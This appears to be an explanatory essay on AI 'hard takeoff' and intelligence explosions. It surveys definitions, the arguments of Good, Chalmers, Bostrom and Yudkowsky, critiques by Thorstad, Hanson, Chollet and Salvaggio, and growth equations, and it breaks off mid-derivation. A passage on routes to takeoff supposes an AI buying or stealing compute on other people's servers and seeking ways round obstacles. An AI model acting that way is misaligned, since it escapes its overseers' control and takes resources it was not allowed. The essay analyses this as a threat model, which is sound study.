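# Hard takeoff in artificial intelligence and why it calls for special care

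## What a hard takeoff is and how it differs from gradual growth

A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff or "foom", is a hypothetical rise in the capability of artificial intelligence from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months. At that speed, people would have too little time to test a system and correct its faults. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades, and people use many intermediate systems along the way. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons a rise might be soft: the learning method may demand more than the available hardware can provide, or the AI may have to learn from real-world events that unfold at their own pace.

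### How developers build and run AI systems

Today's leading AI systems are general-purpose, so one system can write text, produce images and carry out tasks on a computer. Each consists mainly of a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the network examples from an enormous dataset, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A language model trains mostly on text, and its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers then put the network through post-training, for instance by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies of the system as their hardware allows.

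Compute is the hardware and machine time used to train AI systems, run them and carry out research experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that since January 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making systems larger.

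A developer can get a better system by buying more compute or through software progress, which means doing more with a fixed amount of compute by improving algorithms, data or code. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that software improvements alone have recently doubled the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. At that rate, reaching a given level of capability takes half as much compute after 4.5 months and about a sixth as much after a year.

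A trained system is easy to copy, so AI that could do research would be available in large numbers from the start. Chan and his co-authors, who include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, make a rough estimate of how many researchers it would equal. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that systems with expert-level skill would need no more computing power to run than present ones, and nobody knows whether that is true.

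### The improvement loop

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a machine better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations sometimes drop this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it in full.

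This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the work that makes better AI systems, which then do that work even better. It is enough for a company's AI systems to do the research behind its next model; no machine has to rewrite itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that such work could feed back into AI through three separate loops.

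- **Software.** AI systems find better training algorithms, data and post-training methods. The company trains a better model with them and sets that model to work on the next round.
- **Chip technology.** AI systems do the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same factories then turn out better chips, and AI trained or run on those chips does better design work.
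- **Chip production.** AI systems and robots mine the materials and build and operate the factories, so that the number of chips grows, and with it the amount of AI available to design better robots.

The loops differ most in generation time, which is how long one cycle takes. For software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months; post-training changes take much less. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing as many chips as already exist would take roughly a year, which Davidson and colleagues infer from the yearly doubling of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips. Building a new factory takes years. Chan and colleagues likewise write that a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better hardware has to wait for manufacturing and construction.

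The software loop is also likely to close first, because the work happens entirely on computers and the companies that want to automate it already have records of how their staff do it. Much of chip research depends on specialist knowledge that engineers pass on to each other at firms outside the AI industry, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production needs capable robots, which have been slow to arrive.

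For these reasons, most recent discussion of a hard takeoff concerns a software-driven explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms, data and code on a roughly fixed stock of chips. But a loop with a short generation time may still be too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Davidson and colleagues think the chip-production loop, though slow, is more likely to sustain one than the software loop.

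### Definitions in use

The best-known scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for a reading group on the book, measures this time from when a machine reaches human level to "strong superintelligence", which lies beyond the point where a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

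A hard takeoff of days to months overlaps Bostrom's fast and moderate bands, and the quickest part of his scale now looks implausible. Davidson and colleagues call a takeoff of minutes to days very unlikely because compute is scarce and a new model takes about three months to train. They cite a mathematical model in which takeoff takes months even with very aggressive settings. They add that language models arguably reached human level some time ago by the standards of the older debate, and superintelligence did not follow within days. That is a fair point against the fast band, but it is also a problem for the whole scale, because a takeoff is hard to time if people cannot agree on when it started.

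In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test that avoids the problem. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve much faster growth than today's. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never had.

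The test can mislead because economic output may lag behind the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario where AI improves steadily for years but makes up only a tiny share of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative. Output then rises sharply without a four-year doubling beforehand, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast even though the technology developed slowly. A government that watched only the growth figures would also get its warning very late.

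Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They compare progress with the field's own earlier pace, rather than with human level or economic output. If progress ran ten times as fast as it does now, a year's worth would take about five weeks. This approach suits a time when AI systems outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that people can manage. The definition doesn't specify how to count an "advance", and Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a more precise one is left to future work.

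An explosion in this sense can stall before it becomes a full takeoff. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which the software loop quickly produces about a thousandfold gain and then slows, and further progress has to wait for the hardware loops.

### Speed, smoothness and the number of projects

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, defines a hard takeoff as a transition to superintelligence that happens "quickly and suddenly instead of gradually". *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook on AI safety, separates three questions: how fast capability rises, whether it rises smoothly or in a jump, and whether one project pulls ahead of the others or many advance side by side. Many people combine these questions by also picturing a single laboratory at the centre of a hard takeoff.

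Speed and smoothness are the two properties people most often confuse. A jump, or discontinuity, is a departure from the earlier trend, and researchers measure it in years of progress at the old rate. A machine that arrives twenty years before the old trend would have produced it is a twenty-year discontinuity. Growth can be very fast without any jumps. Capability that steadily doubled every five days, for example, would follow a smooth curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for even more extreme growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising but there are still no jumps.

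The word "slow" has made this harder to see, since Christiano uses it to describe the shape of the rise and most readers think it describes how long the rise takes. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be shorter than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff it contributes little until near the end. A reader's comment on the essay gives an example. Suppose that training an AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ calculations, and training one that surpasses people at everything takes 10³⁴. Developers could get from the first to the second in about a year, without any sudden jump or any AI improving itself, just by using about three times as much compute, if compute keeps growing at recent rates.

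Self-improvement can also begin too gradually for anyone to notice. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the change saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is real but negligible. It becomes powerful only near what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. AISafety.info reports that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but still expects a slow takeoff.

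Jumps do not require self-improvement. *Takeoff* describes a hardware overhang, in which the world already has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems and lacks only the software. Once someone writes that software, a large number of these systems can exist almost immediately. A far more efficient training method, found by human researchers, could have a similar effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the idea of foom, originally expected self-improvement to drive the leap. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks that ordinary work by human developers may produce big enough leaps before self-improvement begins.

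In the debate that produced the word "foom", Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed mainly about the number of projects involved. Both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected it to come from one project and Hanson expected it to spread through many. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a wiki, shows that the features can occur in different combinations. Yudkowsky's scenario has an explosion, a discontinuity and a single project far in front, while Christiano's has only the explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, expects an explosion without a discontinuity and allows for a single dominant project.

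Who benefits also depends on which feedback loop drives the takeoff. Davidson and colleagues argue that a software-driven explosion would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, most probably in the United States and possibly a single company. If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would play a part. If it needs many more factories, so would countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

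### A hundredfold rise at three speeds

Suppose a company reviews the safety of its strongest AI system every three months, and capability, by whatever measure one trusts, rises a hundredfold at a steady rate. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings.

| Time for the whole rise | Time per doubling | Quarterly reviews | Rise from one review to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 18 months | 40 | 12% |
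| One year | 8 weeks | 4 | about threefold |
| One month | under 5 days | one at most | up to the full hundredfold |

All three curves are equally smooth. If the rise takes ten years, each review covers a system a little stronger than the last one, and most of what the reviewers learned before still applies. If it takes one year, each review covers a system three times as capable as its predecessor. If it takes one month, there is a two-in-three chance that no review falls within the rise, in which case the next system the reviewers see is a hundred times as capable as the one they last approved.

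For comparison, training efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months rises a hundredfold in two and a half years, which is long enough for ten reviews. Efficiency is not capability, so this is only a rough guide to where present progress falls between the first two rows. The company could review more often, but to fit forty reviews into the one-month rise, it would have to finish one every eighteen hours.

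## The argument from first principles and its critics

The argument for an intelligence explosion predates any AI system that could provide evidence for it. It is based on what designing a machine involves. Most of the disagreement is about whether each new designer can build something more intelligent than itself, by a margin that does not shrink.

### From designing machines to designing better designers

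In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) set out an early version of the argument as a series of engineering steps. He thought that once people could build a machine with the potential of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby by spending many times as much, and get a "baby Newton" for a little more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then undergo an "explosive" development, by which he meant far faster than any science had developed before. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

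Good's better-known argument of 1965 rests on the premises that an ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is such an activity. Some of his contemporaries saw no point in building a machine only as clever as a person, since it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical but thought, without giving a calculation, that spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

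In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if people design a machine that is better at design than any person, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The argument depends on people having designed the first machine, because a machine could otherwise be better at design than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. A machine that people designed lies within the range of what people can design, and a better designer can go beyond that range. The new machine can in turn design a more intelligent one, provided that its extra intelligence again makes it a better designer.

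### Chalmers's premises and their defeaters

Chalmers splits the argument into three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails.

- There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
- If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

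Chalmers defends the premise that there will be AI mainly by arguing that the brain is a physical system, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have argued that a machine could copy human behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The premise needs less defence now than it did in 2010, when he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

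The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are easy to extend, such as machine learning, where a developer who reaches human level can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation is harder to extend, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Today's developers use machine learning, which is one of the methods Chalmers considers extendible.

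Chalmers uses mathematical induction to argue for the step from AI+ to AI++. Let δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If every system can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence, including AI++.

All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. War or an energy shortage would be a situational defeater. A decision not to continue, whether by people or by the AI systems themselves, would be a motivational defeater. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. When he raised this possibility with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, their consensus was that the government would not block such research,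 because a foreign power might then get there first.

The argument can be made without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing, which many people doubt. Chalmers instead uses two abilities. One is an ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that program better still. The other is whatever ability people care about, such as skill in science or war. An explosion in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only if the other ability rises with it, and Chalmers calls it an open question whether it would. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt it, arguing that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability elsewhere. Still, Chalmers points out that the programming system would not need the other ability itself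 if it could build a separate system that had it.

### Whether each gain produces an equal gain

The induction relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first machine designer is 10% more intelligent than its creators, and each later generation improves on the last by 10%, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started. Both sequences begin with the same 10% gain, so no one could tell from the first success which of them was under way.

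Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is brief. He suggests that small differences in design ability produce large differences in what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have. The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and a high return at one moment is no evidence that returns stay high. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed what he did.

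These objections succeed against the example but do not show that the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers regards the matter as unsettled. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 commentaries on his article and was disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on it.

He also argues that even if machines soon came close to the best possible algorithms, they could still be faster and more numerous than people. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. But much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would have saved only part of that time. *Superintelligence 6* credits the writer Kevin Kelly with the general point that faster thought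 would soon be held up by slower processes.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky explained the same problem in terms of investment. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, a man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500. His income rises once and then stays level. If he bought more bonds with each payment, the payments would grow. Yudkowsky complained that people hear "self-improvement" and picture the extra $500, when he meant the reinvestment.

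In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large the returns are when a system uses its thinking to improve its ability to think. He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. When k is below 1, the reaction levels off, and when it is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down.

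The reaction doubled that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how much each cycle returns and how long the cycle takes, which in AI development is the generation time. Yudkowsky says he offers the pile as a simple illustration and does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. Fermi could calculate k in advance because he understood neutrons, but nobody understands the design of minds well enough to do a similar calculation.

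He then describes what the world would look like under three values of k:

- If k is well below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Improving performance takes exponentially more work each time. A million units of work might return six units of improvement, and adding those six to the million would gain almost nothing more.
- If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion". AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up by degrees. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
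- If k is far above 1 and the cycles are short, the result is an explosion.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion, partly from human evolution and partly from economic growth. He argues that all of humanity's growth since the invention of agriculture came from people who could reinvest in tools and institutions but could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could improve the equivalent parts of itself, so its growth should be much steeper. This is a good reason to expect higher returns than in the past, but it does not show how much higher they would be or whether they would last.

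Part of his 2013 scenario is also dated. He pictured an AI that became smart enough to predict protein structures only after it had used up its quick improvements. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that human researchers designed, largely solved that problem in 2020 without an intelligence explosion.

### Optimization power, recalcitrance and crossover

Bostrom put the argument into a formula:

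rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on how one expects the two quantities to change.

Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort put into improving an AI, to rise in two stages. First, AI that reaches human level attracts more money and researchers. Then, past the crossover point, most of the effort comes from the AI itself and grows with its intelligence. He expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, to stay level or fall, so he thinks a takeoff within minutes to years is likely.

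The result depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI does all the work, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and the first doubling takes a year.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Each doubling takes | Time for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | half as long as the one before | just under 2 years |
| stays the same | the same time | 6.6 years |
| rises in proportion | twice as long as the one before | 99 years |

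The self-improvement loop exists in all three rows. If recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula gives infinite intelligence after exactly two years, so some limit must interrupt the growth. In Bostrom's own example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

Bostrom infers falling recalcitrance from the history of computing. If computer capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each doubling took about as much effort as the last, so each added unit of capacity took less. Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, since research on chips grew enormously over the period. He also objects that capacity is not intelligence. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became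 33 million times more intelligent. This is a strong objection to the row with the quickest growth, though slower explosions do not depend on Bostrom's reading of history.

*Superintelligence 6* raises a different objection, about the period before crossover. New money and attention may well increase the effort put into AI, but projects of all kinds attract more effort without ever producing most of their own inputs. More effort also does not always bring faster progress. For example, public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but several measures of progress in the field hardly responded.

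Crossover looks easier to reach now than it did when people pictured a small project catching up with the whole world. A leading AI company already does its own research, so its systems could supply most of the research effort by taking over its staff's work. The company would still have to buy its chips from other firms.

### The demand that growth be sustained

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that accelerating growth would then continue through several orders of magnitude. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it. Even a slight decline in returns becomes large when it compounds over many cycles.

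He adds that rapid growth often stops for reasons that are not apparent in its early stages. A famous 1960 model projected from past growth that world population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Defenders of the intelligence explosion argument mostly agree that ideas get harder to find, and several build this into their models. They reply that the number of researchers would also grow with each advance, so total progress may speed up even as each researcher finds less. Determining which effect is stronger requires measurement.

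Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. This rules out growth without limit, but research at ten times today's pace would still meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. Much of Thorstad's case likewise counts against a rise of many orders of magnitude but leaves a shorter burst possible. He concedes that declining returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

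His argument about performance is less secure. He cites findings that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But the chess and Go gains were measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the unit used to measure it. Chalmers noted that his own argument has the same difficulty, since a change of scale can make it succeed or fail.

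### Whether one project could do it alone

Hanson asks why self-improving AI should differ from other tools that help make better tools. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he imagines a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the set again, and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

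The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. By 1968, the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. Despite its long head start in the most powerful technology of the century, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

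From this Hanson drew a list of conditions that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if past wins help produce the next one. It shrinks if information leaks, if rivals use the same standards, or if firms need each other's products. Hanson thought that information had become much leakier since early human history, and that gains would therefore spread.

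Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a condition he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought Engelbart had too little of it. Engelbart's tools made typing and sharing documents easier, but his team still thought with the same brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would change the mind doing the thinking. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AI systems should build on past wins more than human teams with tools do.

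The Engelbart case is one example, and it is more relevant to whether a single project would dominate than to whether progress would accelerate. It also does not show whether the community must extend beyond one company. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on its own chips. If so, thousands of small insights could accumulate inside that company. But Hanson's community included users with many different needs, and copies of one AI system may not reproduce that variety.

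### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, disputes the idea that intelligence is a property a machine could raise on its own. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which he summarises in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He holds that most human intelligence resides in civilisation and that people's environment, not their brains, limits them today, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep rising with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace.

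*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of technology. People today can do far more than people five centuries ago, with much the same brains. On this view, human progress has come mostly from improvements in techne, and an argument about cleverer individuals leaves out most of what made that progress possible.

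Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence is a superpower that lets its holder reshape the world. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky answers that humans look like this to chimpanzees. He argues that brains must matter as well as surroundings, because chimpanzees in human surroundings do not build civilisations. Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed bodies and culture. If these are essential to intelligence, he argued, developers can give an AI a robotic body, the company of other intelligent systems, or a simulated environment.

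Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists, partly because of a theorem that no method beats all others on average across every possible problem. A contributor to *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of his essay, observes that the theorem matters only where all data are equally likely. The physical world has regularities, and a machine needs to outperform people only in this world.

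These replies weaken Chollet's claim of impossibility, but part of his argument remains. If an AI needs new experiments, new tools and contact with the world to become more capable, it can improve only as quickly as those arrive. Language models start with a great deal of civilisation's written knowledge, which an isolated clever brain lacks, but that knowledge does not include the results of experiments nobody has run.

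### The "self" in self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio points out that much recent progress in AI has come from tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. He accepts that these gains are real and that code is central to building AI, but he doubts that the gains extend to other abilities an AI would need to improve itself, such as choosing a research question or recognising that an approach has failed.

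He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own speaker, which turns sound into noise. Today's AI agents typically run as many copies of a system with the same training. If they keep learning from tasks that resemble what they already do well, their choices may converge. To improve, they need variety and an outside signal of whether a change was worth making.

Yudkowsky had already addressed the word "self" in the 2008 debate. He writes in *Hard Takeoff* that there is nothing magic about it. If an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether it calls the new code itself. This resolves any puzzle about identity but does not answer Salvaggio's concern about the signal, since an AI that writes a new AI still needs a way to tell that the new one is better.

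AI companies do not run a closed loop, however. Their systems propose changes, and the companies do training runs to find out whether the changes help. Customers also provide information by using the product. Salvaggio grants that supplying the necessary variety is "not an impossible task", though he thinks it would take a very different arrangement from having agents work on tasks that a program can grade. An explosion also requires AI systems to take over enough of the judgement in this process. He and his opponents disagree about how close current systems are to doing so, and only experiments can settle that.

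### Routes to a hard takeoff without recursion

Recursion is only one of five sources of sudden change that Yudkowsky named in the 2008 debate. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* begins with cascades, in which one improvement opens the way to another. In his reply to Chollet, he pointed out that Go programs had recently become much stronger at impressive speed without anything resembling a self-improving AI.

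One route to a hard takeoff is a decisive insight. If researchers are only one idea short of a far more capable system, progress will look slow until someone has that idea, and very fast afterwards. Bostrom gives this as a reason why recalcitrance might suddenly drop. Thorstad replies that Bostrom is restating the hope without giving evidence for it, and a comment on *Superintelligence 6* notes that one could say the same of any technology, though such jumps rarely happen on a large scale. *AI Takeoff* cites the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that small changes to a mind can have large effects, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's position.

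A hard takeoff could also come from a hardware overhang, in which better software would let existing chips do much more. Bostrom adds a similar reserve of knowledge, since a machine that could read and understand would quickly absorb what people have written. *Superintelligence 6* replies that these reserves have probably been used up by the time AI reaches human level, because developers exploit every easy source of improvement on the way. This has turned out largely right for written knowledge, since companies already train language models on enormous amounts of text. It is less certain for hardware, because even though companies keep their chips busy, a much more efficient algorithm would let the same chips do far more.

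An AI might also buy or steal access to far more hardware on other people's servers, as in Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario. He observes that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, may actively look for a way round an obstacle. How much compute it could gain depends on how much it starts with. A system running on a thousandth of the world's suitable chips could in principle expand a thousandfold, while one that already had a tenth of them could expand only tenfold. Capturing compute would therefore give a smaller proportional gain to an AI at a company with one of the world's largest computing fleets than to one at the kind of small project people imagined in 2008. Even so, a tenfold expansion within days would leave the company little time to respond.

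### What reasoning alone can and cannot establish

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parallel showing that the form of Good's argument is not enough to prove its conclusion. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that people may be unable to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the human brain would stop the process in any case. AI may well escape these problems, since developers can redesign and copy a machine, but the form of the argument does not establish that it will.

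The reasoning establishes that the loop is coherent. It doesn't require a machine to do anything impossible, and no critic has found a contradiction in it. The critics dispute how large the returns would be, how long they would last and how widely the gains would spread.

The argument from first principles cannot establish how fast a takeoff would be. Chalmers's induction doesn't mention time, so it would be just as valid if each generation took a century. He adds "soon after" because he expects machines to run on faster hardware than brains, and in this argument he takes the phrase to mean within decades. Bostrom started from much the same idea and arrived at a range of minutes to years.

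Attempts to derive the speed of takeoff from the argument rely on an assumption that the argument doesn't contain. In an example published in 1996, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once AI systems are the designers, each doubling also makes them work twice as fast. The next doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years. The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky assumed that only thinking takes time. If each doubling requires a new chip factory that takes two years to build, however fast its designers think, the doublings don't speed up.

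Yudkowsky came to agree that no mathematics can predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argues that real development will include jumps, bottlenecks and insights that no model anticipates. He still expected a fast takeoff, but Hanson, who had followed the same argument closely, did not expect one project to pull far ahead of the others.

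## The mathematics of self-reinforcing progress

Yudkowsky gave up on predicting a hard takeoff with equations, but equations can still show under what conditions a loop in which AI improves AI will speed up, keep a steady pace or die away. Most current models adapt an equation that economists use to explain how a growing number of researchers keeps technology advancing.

### Growth that depends on its own level

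Let A stand for the quality of AI software and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. In the simplest feedback loop, the speed is proportional to the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA

The solution is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level and k is the growth rate. Every doubling takes the same time. If A doubles every 4.5 months, k is about 0.15 per month.

Doubling A might more than double the speed of progress, or less than double it. Raising A to a power p allows for both:

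dA/dt = kA^p

The growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A, then equals kA^(p−1).

- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p = 0, A rises in a straight line, and with p = ½, it eventually rises with the square of time.
- If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last. With p = 2, the fraction is one half.

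Bostrom's formula gives p = 2 if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, p = 1 if it is constant, and p = 0 if it is proportional to intelligence.

When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many doublings fit into a limited period. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line (an asymptote) at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) recalls his surprise that an exponent of only 2 was enough to produce one. In his units, the singularity comes at time 1 for an exponent of 2, time 10 for 1.1 and time 1,000 for 1.001. It comes later as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

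The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. As he understands them, people who use a model with a vertical asymptote claim only that it fits a large part of the growth better than an exponential does, and that some factor it omits becomes dominant before the asymptote.

### Putting AI in the place of researchers

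The economist Charles Jones published the equation behind most recent models in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more people work at the same time. In Jones's account it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 1, the growth rate a given team can achieve halves each time A doubles.

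With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 rules out even exponential growth. Jones attributed technology's steady advance to exponential population growth, which kept adding researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

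dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

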